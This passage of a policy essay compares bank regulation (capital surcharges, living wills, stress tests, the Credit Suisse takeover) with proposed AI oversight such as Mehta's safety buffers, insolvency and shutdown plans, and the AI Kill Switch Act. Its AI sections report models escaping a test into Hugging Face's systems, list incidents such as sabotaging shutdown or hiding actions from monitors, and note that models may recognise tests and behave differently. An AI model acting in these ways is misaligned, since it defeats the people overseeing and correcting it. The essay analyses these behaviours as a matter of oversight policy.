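Vipra and Korinek (2023) suggested an early version of this idea in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings Institution paper. They wrote that the leading models could come to direct production across much of an industry, and one error could then halt the industry. They proposed that regulators could require frontier developers to invest proportionally in safety research, just as large banks have to fund themselves with capital in proportion to their risks.

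Competition may push AI developers to release models quickly and spend too little on safety research, since a company that spends more than its rivals bears the extra cost alone. A minimum level of safety spending that applied to all developers would remove part of that disadvantage.

But Vipra and Korinek didn't say how large the investment should be or what it should be proportional to. If the rule were 5 percent of revenue, Anthropic would owe about $3.5 billion a year at its recent rate of sales, while a laboratory with a more dangerous model and no customers would owe nothing. If the rule were instead a share of the computing power used for training, that laboratory would have to contribute, but the developer of a small model running in thousands of hospitals would owe very little.

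Safety research is also hard to define. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could meet much of the requirement by relabelling work it was already doing. An accountant could check that the money had been spent, but not whether it had made a disaster less likely. A billion dollars of capital absorbs a billion dollars of losses at any bank, but the same amount spent on research might solve an important problem or find nothing useful.

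The proposal is more persuasive as a way to fund research that companies neglect than as a substitute for capital. Research results can help every developer, including those that didn't pay for them. That is a good reason to require contributions, but it also makes a developer's contribution weak evidence of how safe its own models are.

### Mehta's safety buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme for models that developers use inside their own companies, where the most capable versions often run first and few rules apply. A riskier model would need a larger "buffer", meaning more testing, more independent audits and tighter limits on use. Three measures would determine the size of the buffer.

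*Effective Compute-at-Risk* (ECAR) is an estimate of how much damage the model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, scaled so that the most widely used model is 1.

*Cumulative Red-Team Hours* (CRTH) measures how thoroughly people have tested the model by trying to make it misbehave:

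CRTH = the sum, over all groups of testers, of hours × independence × access

Independence goes up to 1 for testers with no ties to the developer. Access ranges from 0.2, for testers who can only query the model, to 1, for those who can examine its internal workings.

The *Alignment Robustness Score* (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely when people attack it or give it long and unfamiliar tasks.

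Mehta's example is an invented model, Model X, that works as a research agent inside a large developer. It took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its estimated autonomy is 0.70 and its estimated reach is 0.15, because only about 400 researchers use it but it can change code that other systems rely on. That gives:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

However, the developer hasn't fully disclosed which tools the model can use, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses those higher values, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵. The top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X is in it only because of the uncertainty. Under this approach, a developer that hides information would face stricter requirements.

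Three groups have tested Model X:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| An outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government AI institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,680** | | | **588** |

Model X is 412 hours short of the 1,000 counted hours required for the top tier, and its robustness score of 0.62 is below the required 0.75. The developer would have to cut off most of the model's network access, stop it from changing shared code until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and pay for more outside testing.

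The weights would give developers a useful incentive to let independent testers see more, since that might be the cheapest way to comply. The developer's own team would have to work almost 1,400 more hours to make up the missing 412, while the government institute could do it in 412 if it had full access to the model.

The scheme also has a counterpart to the G-SIB list. A laboratory would become a "Systemically Important AI Institution" if its failure or compromise would have serious consequences for the wider AI industry, because of its models' capabilities, its share of computing power or the number of other systems built on its models. All its buffers would rise with its overall importance. Mehta gives no formula for that increase, so the part of the scheme closest to a bank surcharge is the least developed.

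Measuring autonomy against the industry's leader is also a problem, because a model can drop out of the top tier without changing. If a rival built an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's highest plausible autonomy would fall from 0.85 to about 0.43 and its ECAR to about 3.2 × 10²⁵, which is below the top tier. Mehta sees it as an advantage that the scale moves with the frontier, and would tighten requirements across the industry when capabilities advance quickly. That might offset the fall, depending on how a regulator sets the adjustment.

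### Without a unit of risk

The Fed's formula requires an estimate of how much harm a bank's failure would do and a curve relating capital to the chance of failure. A regulator could try to estimate the harm from an AI developer's failure, perhaps by counting the critical services that couldn't quickly switch to another model. It shouldn't copy Basel's categories, because ease of replacement matters a great deal for AI, and Basel caps that category while the second US method drops it.

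Drawing the curve is the bigger obstacle. The Fed could draw one because it had almost three decades of data on bank losses, all in the same unit. AI risk has no agreed unit and no comparable record. Mehta requires 1,000 hours of testing for a model in the top tier. A model that could do four times as much damage should be a quarter as likely to cause a disaster, but nobody knows whether that would take 2,000 hours of testing, 20,000, or something other than testing.

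Mehta says that all the thresholds are illustrative and concedes that the scheme could give false assurance, because its ratios and tiers look rigorous but rest on layers of estimates. Mehta proposes calibrating the measures through exercises in which one team simulates an attack or an accident and another responds. The exercises would measure things like how quickly people notice and fix a problem. That would be useful, but a few exercises can't show how often a rare disaster will happen.

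Developers would also have a reason to improve their scores without becoming safer. Banks have done this with risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. The Basel Committee responded by setting a floor for a bank's total at 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives. Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's figures and the standard ones, and outside audits. These measures would help with ECAR, where two trained assessors could at least compare their answers. They would help less with the robustness score, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

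A regulator could still ask more of the developers whose failures would do more harm. It could, for example, require twice as much independent testing from a developer whose models run in critical services, and adjust that multiple as evidence accumulates. The first bank surcharges also involved much judgement, as the choice of reference bank shows. But the Fed could estimate what an extra percentage point of capital would achieve, whereas an AI regulator would have to guess what extra testing would achieve.

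### Harm that money can't repair

Insurance, bonds and reserves work best for harm that can be measured in money. If a model's failure stops a retailer from taking orders for a day, the retailer can estimate its lost sales and the developer can compensate it. Money does much less for people who die because a hospital's systems fail, and it can't recover a dangerous model once thieves have copied it.

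Some harms could also exceed what a developer can pay. If a company is worth $50 billion and its model causes $500 billion of damage, the company can lose no more than $50 billion. The other $450 billion falls on the victims or the government, so the company has too little reason to prevent the damage. A larger reserve would narrow the gap, but no company could cover the worst cases.

Proportional safety spending avoids the problem of compensation because it is meant to prevent the harm. But a developer could spend the required amount, discover a serious danger and release the model anyway. Vipra and Korinek separately raise the possibility of keeping these models out of some critical systems, which would protect more directly against irreversible harm.

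Mehta's scheme is stronger here because its buffers include limits on use. Model X can't change shared code until it has had an independent audit, however much money its developer has. This would also delay models that turn out to be harmless, hurting the developer and its customers. But when harm can't be undone, the delay is easier to justify than relying on compensation. Mehta also notes that AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend in an emergency, so people would have fewer ways to respond if the precautions failed.

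## Requiring plans for failure and for shutdown

A surcharge makes a large bank less likely to fail, but one will eventually fail anyway. Living wills are how regulators prepare for that.

### What a bank has to write down

According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Resolution Plans* (2023), a full American living will has to explain:

- which operations are critical, meaning that their loss would threaten the country's financial stability
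- how much cash and capital each important subsidiary would need, and where it would come from
- what the bank would do as it failed, and how long each step would take
- how it would value the businesses it might have to sell
- what could stop the plan from working, and what the bank is doing about it

In its plan, the bank has to assume that it might fail during a severe recession, and it can't count on extraordinary government support. Its directors must approve the plan, but a bankruptcy court doesn't have to follow it.

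The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review each plan together and normally respond within a year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review of resolution plans; resubmission of deficient resolution plans* distinguishes a "deficiency", which could make the plan unworkable, from a "shortcoming", which only raises doubts. If both agencies find that a plan isn't credible or wouldn't allow an orderly bankruptcy, the bank usually has 90 days to submit a better one. If the new plan fails too, the agencies can demand more capital or limit the bank's growth. After two more years, they can order the bank to sell businesses.

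### The rejected plans

In August 2014 the regulators criticised the second round of plans from 11 large banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014), the banks had made unrealistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and regulators would behave, and had failed to make, or even identify, the structural changes that would make them easier to wind down.

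The FDIC declared all 11 plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve didn't. The penalties require a joint decision, so the FDIC's finding had no legal consequences, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *Federal Reserve and FDIC Require First Wave Filers to Show Significant Progress*.

The agencies went further in April 2016. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) reports that the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan, State Street and Wells Fargo, and gave the banks until 1 October to fix the problems. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's, so neither bank faced the penalties. Citigroup's plan passed, although the agencies found shortcomings in it.

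Four of the five banks fixed their plans in time. In December the agencies decided that Wells Fargo hadn't, and barred it from setting up international banking units or buying companies other than banks. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after it submitted a better plan.

The Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* describes how regulators had asked banks to simplify their legal structures and to use contracts that trading partners couldn't cancel as soon as a parent company went bankrupt. The regulators also wanted services that several subsidiaries shared, such as computer systems, to keep running if the bank failed.

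Large banks reorganised by closing or merging subsidiaries and moving shared services into separately funded companies. Some, including JPMorgan, set up an intermediate company to hold cash for the bank's subsidiaries to use in a crisis. The biggest banks also signed an industry agreement that limits the right to cancel derivatives when a parent company fails. These changes address real dangers, such as the rush to cancel contracts that officials feared in the LTCM case. But no American G-SIB has failed since, so nobody knows whether the changes are enough.

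Regulators now seem satisfied with banks' resolution plans. In May 2026 they reported no deficiencies or shortcomings in the latest plans from the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026).

Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, abstained from the FDIC's vote on the letters. In a statement published by his office (OCC, 2026), he said that a G-SIB's failure would almost certainly not follow its plan. He also objected that regulators had used feedback letters to impose costly requirements without asking for public comment.

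Gould is probably right that a real failure would depart from the plan, but some of the preparation would still help. A bank that can list its contracts and cash needs within hours is easier to wind down under any plan, and Lehman couldn't produce such a list in 2008. His objection is stronger against detailed scenarios than against this basic readiness.

### How a parent can fail while its bank stays open

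A large bank usually belongs to a parent company that does little except own it. The parent can go bankrupt while the bank keeps serving customers, but only if the parent has borrowed from the right lenders.

Here is an invented group, in billions of dollars:

| | Owns | Owes | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | Loans and cash: 100 | 82 to depositors and other outsiders, 10 to its parent | 8 |
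| The parent | The bank's shares: 8; its loan to the bank: 10 | 10 to bondholders | 8 |

Suppose the bank loses 9 on bad loans. It now owns 91 and owes 92, so it is insolvent. The parent then takes the loss in four steps:

1. The parent cancels its loan to the bank. The bank now owes only 82 and has capital of 9, so it can stay open.
2. The parent is now insolvent, because it owns a bank worth 9 and owes its bondholders 10. It files for bankruptcy.
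3. The parent's shareholders lose everything, which is 8.
4. The bondholders give up their claim to 10 and receive shares in the bank worth 9. They lose 1.

Neither the depositors nor the government loses anything. Without the bonds, the parent would have had nothing to cancel, and the bank's other lenders would have had to take the loss.

The bonds have to be long-term, because short-term lenders would withdraw their money when trouble started. Ownership matters too, because losses on bonds held by other banks spread to those banks. International standards generally require a G-SIB's capital and loss-absorbing debt together to equal at least 18 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

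The method has two limits. A loss of 20 would exceed the 18 that shareholders and bondholders have at stake, so the bank would still be insolvent. And cancelling the bank's debt to bondholders doesn't bring in any cash. If frightened depositors demanded 50 the next morning, the bank would have to borrow it or sell loans at fire-sale prices.

American banks plan to do all this in an ordinary bankruptcy court. If that looked too dangerous, the government could use the Orderly Liquidation Authority, which Congress created in 2010 as an alternative to bankruptcy, according to GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies*. The FDIC, rather than a court, would then take over the parent company. The government has never used this power.

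### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was the first G-SIB to need such a plan. It had suffered years of scandals and losses, and customers withdrew about 138 billion Swiss francs in deposits in the last quarter of 2022. In March 2023 the failure of Silicon Valley Bank made investors nervous about banks everywhere. On 15 March the chairman of Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, Saudi National Bank, ruled out investing more, and Credit Suisse's share price plunged.

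The Swiss authorities had a plan like the one in the example, under which they could have written off Credit Suisse's shares and converted more than 50 billion francs of its bonds into new shares. Instead, they announced on 19 March that UBS, the other big Swiss bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in additional loans, half of them guaranteed by the government, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on some assets.

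Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said afterwards that following the emergency plan would have been legal but would have done considerable economic damage. Officials worried that putting a G-SIB through an untried procedure, days after bank failures in the United States, could set off an international crisis. A takeover also gave customers a bank they trusted. Credit Suisse's reported ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets had been about 14 percent at the end of 2022, well above the minimum, but confidence in the bank had fallen, and more capital might not have restored it.

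The Financial Stability Board reviewed the case in October 2023 and concluded that the international framework was sound and that the Swiss plan had been a workable alternative. But it found that authorities needed to develop better ways to provide cash to a bank after converting its debt, settle how American securities law applied when foreign bonds became shares, and prepare more than one way to handle a failure. The Board had helped write the rules it was judging, and its claim that the plan would have worked cannot be checked.

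A living will is supposed to make a bank's failure less damaging than a rescue. Swiss officials evidently still thought that following Credit Suisse's plan would do too much damage, and UBS's willingness to buy the bank gave them a less damaging option. Private investors still bore large losses. Shareholders lost most of their money, and the regulator wrote off about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis. UBS gave up the government's guarantees within five months without making a claim on them.

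The write-off was controversial because bondholders normally get paid before shareholders, who received 3 billion francs. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the write-off unlawful, and the regulator said it would appeal. Investors may panic sooner if they can't tell in advance who will bear a loss.

The Swiss government proposed reforms in June 2025, the most expensive of which concerns foreign subsidiaries. If a Swiss parent bank funds a subsidiary worth 10 with 6 of capital and 4 of debt, and the subsidiary collapses, the parent loses 10 but has only 6 of capital to cover the loss. Under the proposal, UBS would have to fund its foreign subsidiaries entirely with capital, which the government estimated would require up to $26 billion more capital. UBS called this disproportionate. The government also wanted a permanent law on emergency loans to large banks and the power for its regulator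 to fine them. The government opened a consultation on the capital rule in September 2025 and planned to send a bill to parliament in 2026, to take effect in 2028 at the earliest.

### A plan for a developer's insolvency

An AI developer needs simpler arrangements for failure than a bank does, because ordinary American bankruptcy law already lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. Several airlines have kept flying while bankrupt. A bank would struggle to stay open because its depositors would leave, but a developer could keep operating if it had enough cash to serve its customers.

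The plan should first identify who would keep the models running. A cloud company generally can't cancel a developer's contract just because the developer has filed for bankruptcy, though the developer must pay for what it uses after filing. The developer can also drop contracts it no longer wants, leaving the supplier with a claim for damages on which it may recover little. A bankrupt Anthropic could therefore give up computing power it had ordered for training new models and keep what it needed to serve customers. The plan should specify how much computing power serving customers would require.

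Customers have little protection of their own if a frontier developer fails. A business that licenses software and has a copy can usually keep using it after the seller goes bankrupt. But most customers of frontier developers have no copy of the model. They send requests to the developer's computers, and if those computers shut down, they can no longer use the model.

*What if Facebook goes down?* (Öhman and Aggarwal, 2020) proposes a category of "systemically important technological institutions", which would have to plan for their own failure. A regulator could speed up insolvency proceedings and order a failing company to keep essential services running or help transfer them to another provider.

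They thought Facebook was more likely to close its main platform by choice, as Google did with the consumer version of its social network Google+, than to go bankrupt. A company might also close an unprofitable service that people in some places still depended on. In Laos, for example, Facebook had practically become the internet. An AI developer could similarly retire an old model that earned little but still ran in hospitals, so its plan should also cover voluntary closures.

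The plan should also specify who would hold the *model weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A bankruptcy court would treat the weights as an asset to sell for the creditors' benefit, and the highest bidder might have poor security or plan to remove the safeguards. A lender would also have a claim on the weights if the developer had pledged them as collateral. The plan should name acceptable buyers and let them test the model without receiving a copy.

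User data raises a different problem. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it had data on about 15 million customers. The court appointed an ombudsman to advise it on customers' privacy. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder then bought the business for $305 million. American law provides for such an ombudsman when a sale of consumers' data would break the company's privacy policy, but the court can still approve the sale.

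Öhman and Aggarwal, who wrote mainly about EU law, found that people would struggle to get their data back even where they had a right to it, because Facebook had mixed the data of its different services and users. They suggested requiring companies to keep such data separate. That would help with the conversations an AI developer stores, but not with what a model has already learned from them, because deleting a conversation doesn't remove its influence from the model's weights.

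Their paper leaves out employees and creditors, on the grounds that their interests are much the same in any company's failure. That is reasonable for Facebook but less so for an AI developer, because some of its employees protect people outside the company by watching for criminals misusing the models and guarding the weights against theft.

Bankruptcy law gives priority to wages for work done after the filing, but it doesn't make a company keep any particular team. Creditors would have reason to cut teams that bring in no revenue. A regulator could make the developer put money for these teams in a trust that creditors can't claim. Suppose serving critical customers costs $300 million a month and the safety and security staff cost $50 million. Six months of both would cost $2.1 billion, which is a small sum for Anthropic today but would be hard to raise after bankruptcy.

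### A plan for stopping a model

A shutdown plan has to cover cases in which the developer has plenty of money. It should name the people who can stop a model, including deputies for nights and holidays, and set a time limit that the developer has to meet in drills. It also has to cover every place where the model runs. Amazon and Google sell Claude through their own clouds, so shutting Claude down would mean stopping it on their systems as well as Anthropic's. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

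Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in Congress on 23 July 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that they cited the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The text that Lieu posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A system is covered only if the company also offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Like the thresholds for California's fuller duties, these would miss both a powerful model with few customers and a small one that many hospitals use. The Department of Homeland Security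 would update these definitions every year and could change who is covered.

Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means one of these events outside a structured test:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
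- a model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

After such an incident, the department could order the company to take measures up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and, as far as practicable, warn its users. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

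Officials could issue orders only after an incident has occurred. Amazon's researchers got round a safeguard on Fable 5, but that alone probably wouldn't have counted as an incident, so the government would still have needed export controls to act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also questions whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach, because it began in a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. A better trigger would also include strong evidence that a disaster is likely. That would give officials more room to misuse the power, so the courts would need to review their orders quickly.

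The penalties are also small for the largest developers. Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million. Anthropic's recent revenue was about $190 million a day. If an order stopped a model that brought in half of that, obeying would cost the company $95 million a day in sales, almost five times the maximum fine. The government could also sue, and few companies would openly defy a court, but a fine based on revenue would be a stronger deterrent.

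The bill says little about who depends on a model. If a hospital uses Claude only through another company's software, a warning sent to Anthropic's direct customers could reach the hospital too late. The shutdown plan would need a register of critical uses, like the one EU banks keep of their technology contracts, but the developer could complete it only if each company in the supply chain reported its own customers' uses.

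According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

### When the two plans conflict

Suppose a bankrupt developer is still serving 40 hospitals that use its model to decide which scans doctors should see first. The insolvency plan is working, and a buyer has offered $5 billion for the model. Then engineers find that the model has been hiding some of its actions from the monitoring system, and the government orders a shutdown.

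The order would probably still be enforceable in bankruptcy. Bankruptcy stops most creditors from collecting their debts, but it generally doesn't stop the government from enforcing safety rules. It does limit the collection of fines, so the threat of a $20 million daily fine would be less of a deterrent to a company that already couldn't pay its debts. The company's creditors would also have a strong reason to dispute the order, because it might lead the buyer to withdraw its offer.

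The plans should settle this in advance by giving a valid shutdown order priority over the interests of creditors. Deciding what happens to the hospitals is harder. The AI Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. If only one ability is faulty, the hospitals might keep using the others. But a model that hides its actions may not be safe to run at all, and an earlier version could have the same flaw. The hospitals would then need another company's model, or enough staff to sort the scans themselves.

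The plans also conflict over what to do with the weights. Keeping a spare copy with a second company would make it easier to keep the service running after a bankruptcy, but it would be one more copy to secure and switch off. The bill's requirement to preserve the weights helps investigators find out what went wrong, but it also means someone could buy or steal a dangerous model. A regulator should have to approve any sale of the model after a shutdown order, even if that means creditors get nothing for it.

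Customers who can switch quickly make both plans easier to carry out. A regulator could have the 40 hospitals work without the model for one day each year, with the model still available if something goes wrong. If the hospitals coped, officials would have less reason to delay a shutdown or to rescue the developer. If they didn't, the regulator would learn how long the insolvency reserve had to last.

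## How bank stress tests work and what publishing the results did

In a stress test, bank supervisors calculate what a recession would do to each bank, because they can't stage one. Some people now want to adapt this method for AI developers.

### The test of 2009

In early 2009 investors couldn't tell which large American banks were going to fail. The biggest all met the minimum capital rules, but their capital figures reflected losses they had already recorded, and investors were worried about the losses to come. Michael Barr, who was at the Treasury in 2009 and later joined the Federal Reserve's board, recalled in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that investors assumed the worst. That pushed down bank shares and made it harder for banks to raise the capital they needed.

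Supervisors tested 19 firms at once. Bernanke (2009) said in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that the firms held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system and that more than 150 specialists worked on the test.

Every firm estimated its losses and income for 2009 and 2010 under the same two scenarios. One followed the forecasts of the time, and the other assumed a deeper and longer recession. Supervisors gave the firms a range of loss rates for each kind of loan, such as 18 to 20 percent for credit cards in the worse scenario. A firm could use a lower rate if it had evidence that its borrowers were safer. Supervisors then checked the firms' estimates against their own.

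At the end of 2010, each firm had to have common equity (the money of its ordinary shareholders) worth at least 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and at least 6 percent on a broader measure of capital. Here is the calculation for Morgan Stanley, in billions of dollars. The two amounts marked "about" are inferred from the published figures.

| | |
|---|---|
| Common equity at the end of 2008 | 17.8 |
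| Projected losses over two years | −19.7 |
| Projected income and reserves | +7.1 |
| Preferred dividends and other adjustments | about −1.1 |
| Common equity left at the end of 2010 | about 4.1 |
| Required: 4 percent of 310.6 in risk-weighted assets | 12.4 |
| **Shortfall** | **8.3** |

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) put the 19 firms' losses in the worse scenario at $600 billion. Nine firms had enough capital to get through it. The other ten were short by a combined $185 billion, measured from the end of 2008. By the time the results came out in May 2009, some of the ten had sold businesses, exchanged other securities for common shares or earned more than the scenario assumed, which cut the shortfall to $75 billion. Bank of America had the largest remaining shortfall, at $33.9 billion, while Morgan Stanley's had fallen to $1.8 billion.

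Supervisors normally keep the results of bank examinations secret. This time they published each firm's losses and shortfall, because they thought openness would do more to restore confidence. The ten firms had a month to write a plan and until early November to carry it out. A firm that couldn't raise the money privately could apply to the Treasury, which offered to buy shares that could later convert into common equity.

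Nine of the ten found private money in time. The tenth, the car-finance company GMAC, got additional money from the Treasury. According to a follow-up notice the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009) circulated in November, common equity at the ten firms had risen by more than $77 billion.

The Treasury's offer made it much safer to publish bad results. If a supervisor announces that a bank is $10 billion short and nobody will provide the money, lenders have good reason to pull their funds. With the Treasury ready to fill the gap, the announcement mostly threatens shareholders, whose stake would shrink. But this makes it hard to tell what calmed investors. They may have been reassured by the information, or by the government's backing of 19 named firms, which is close to an explicit guarantee. Barr himself said the backstop played a big role. Bank shares had also started to recover in March,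 two months before the results.

### From an emergency measure to a yearly requirement

The Dodd-Frank Act made stress tests permanent. The annual tests began in 2011, according to Cook's *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026). The Federal Reserve tests banks with at least $250 billion in assets every year and generally tests those with $100 billion to $250 billion every other year.

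The Fed changed the method in two ways. It now projects most losses with its own models, using data from the banks, so a bank gains less from being optimistic about its loans. It also requires unemployment in the scenario to peak at 10 percent or more, however healthy the economy is. Previously it built the scenario by making the current forecast worse, which produces a mild test during a boom, when banks are taking the most risk. In the 2026 scenario, house prices also fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices by 39 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026).

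At first, a bank that did badly in the test could lose permission to pay dividends or buy back its shares. The Fed could also object if the bank's capital planning was poor, even if its test results were good. Banks complained that this was subjective and unpredictable. In 2020 the Fed stopped objecting on those grounds and began using a formula to turn each bank's test result into a capital requirement, the *stress capital buffer*.

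Suppose a bank starts the test with common equity worth 13 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and the ratio falls to 9.5 percent at its lowest point in the scenario. The bank also plans to pay dividends worth 0.5 percent over the next year. Its buffer is:

(13 − 9.5) + 0.5 = 4 percent

The buffer can't be lower than 2.5 percent. If the bank's ratio had fallen only to 12 percent, the sum would have been 1.5 percent, but the bank would still have needed a buffer of 2.5 percent.

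The bank adds the buffer to a basic minimum of 4.5 percent and, if it is a G-SIB, to its capital surcharge. With a 4 percent buffer and a 2 percent surcharge, it needs 10.5 percent. If it falls below that level, it has to limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The buffer depends on how much the bank would lose, not on its starting ratio, so a bank that starts at 11 percent and falls to 7.5 in the test gets the same 4 percent.

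Large banks' common equity has risen from roughly 5 percent of risk-weighted assets during the financial crisis to 12 percent or more. Barr credits the stress tests with part of this increase. Other capital rules also became stricter over the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much the tests contributed.

### What investors learned

Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined how share prices reacted to the 2009 test. They used an event study, the method O'Hara and Shaw had applied to the 1984 too-big-to-fail announcement. Investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. When the results came out, shares in banks with larger shortfalls than investors seemed to expect did worse than the others. This suggests that the supervisors knew something useful that investors didn't,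 although the study covers fewer than 20 firms in one very unusual spring.

Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner studied later tests in a 2017 paper. An ordinary event study averages price changes across banks, so it can miss the effect of these tests when good news about one bank cancels out bad news about another. They instead measured the size of each move regardless of its direction. They found that shares of tested banks moved more than usual, and were traded more, when the Fed published results. The effect seemed larger for riskier banks and those with more debt.

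If share prices move after the results are published, that shows investors learned something, but not that publication made banks safer. Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra, who reviewed the arguments in 2014, thought publication was good for financial stability overall but saw several ways it could do harm. Managers might choose loans that look good in the test over loans that are better for the bank. Investors might overreact to one public number and start a run. They might also do less research of their own, leaving supervisors with less to learn from market prices. Flannery and his co-authors looked for signs that stock analysts were doing less work on tested banks and found none.

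Goldstein and Sapra also warned that publication could stop banks from sharing risks with one another. Goldstein and Yaron Leitner modeled this mathematically in a 2018 paper. In a simplified version of their model, ten banks each own assets that will turn out to be worth either 110 or 70, and each bank needs to sell its assets for at least 100 to survive. Only the regulator knows which assets are worth more.

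In normal times, eight of the ten banks are strong, so the average bank's assets are worth 102. If the regulator publishes nothing, buyers pay 102 for any bank's assets, and all ten survive. If the regulator publishes every result, buyers offer the two weak banks only 70, and both fail.

In a crisis, only five of the banks are strong, and the average asset value falls to 90. If the regulator publishes nothing, all ten banks fail. Publishing every result saves the five strong ones. But the regulator can save six by announcing only "pass" or "fail" and passing the five strong banks and one weak one. The assets in that group are worth 103 on average, and buyers who understand the policy will pay that much.

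This works only if the regulator is strict. If it passed a second weak bank, the average would fall below 99 and all seven would fail. The example leaves out the option American officials had in 2009, which was to publish every result and make sure the weak banks could get more capital.

### Two tests that gave false comfort

European supervisors published the results of stress tests in 2010 and 2011, and almost every bank passed. In July 2010 only 7 of 91 banks failed, with a total shortfall of €3.5 billion. The two largest Irish banks, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of the cost of supporting its banks.

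The European Banking Authority, a new EU agency, ran the next test. In July 2011 it reported that 8 of 90 banks had failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €2.5 billion. The French-Belgian bank Dexia passed easily. The test projected that its capital ratio would be 10.4 percent in the bad scenario, and the requirement was 5 percent. By October Dexia had lost much of its short-term funding, and governments had to break it up and guarantee its borrowing.

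The scenarios were too mild about government debt, which worried investors most. Many European banks owned large amounts of Greek, Irish and Portuguese government bonds, but neither scenario included a government default. Officials had an obvious reason to leave one out, since publishing it would have meant admitting that a euro-area government might not pay. When the Authority checked the banks again in late 2011, it valued government bonds at market prices, raised the required capital ratio to 9 percent, and found a shortfall of about €115 billion.

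Dexia might have passed even under a harsher scenario, because the test measured losses and Dexia's immediate problem was a run. American stress tests don't measure the risk of a run either. They also generally assume a recession in which interest rates fall, so a bank that would lose money if rates rose can still pass. Silicon Valley Bank lost heavily on its bonds when rates rose before it failed in 2023, although it wasn't yet due for a Fed stress test.

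The 2011 test's one strength was the detail it disclosed. The European Banking Authority published thousands of figures for each bank, including its holdings of government bonds by country, so outsiders who found the scenario unrealistic could work out the bank's losses under a harsher one.

The methods of the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were much more public, but the test still failed. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for the two mortgage companies, OFHEO, and told it to use a stress test to set part of their capital requirement. OFHEO published the whole model as a regulation in 2001, so the companies could calculate their own results. They kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. The Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into them.

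Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen investigated the failure in 2015 by comparing the mortgage defaults that OFHEO's model predicted with the actual defaults. They found a large and growing gap. In all the years the model was in force, OFHEO hadn't updated it with new data or added variables as lending changed. The assumed fall in house prices was also too small.

Barr cites this paper as a warning against publishing stress test models. The comparison is partly fair, because once a model is part of a regulation, changing it requires a slow public procedure in which companies that like the old version can object. But the paper shows that OFHEO let its model become outdated, not that publication was the reason. A secret model can also become outdated, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

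### What was public before 2025

In the argument about the Fed's openness, it is easy to confuse the scenario with the model. The *scenario* describes an imaginary recession, including how far house prices fall. The *model* is the set of equations used to calculate, for example, how much a particular bank would lose on its mortgages if house prices fell 30 percent.

| | Before the changes | Under the new rules |
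|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | The Fed published the final version by 15 February each year | The public can comment on a draft first |
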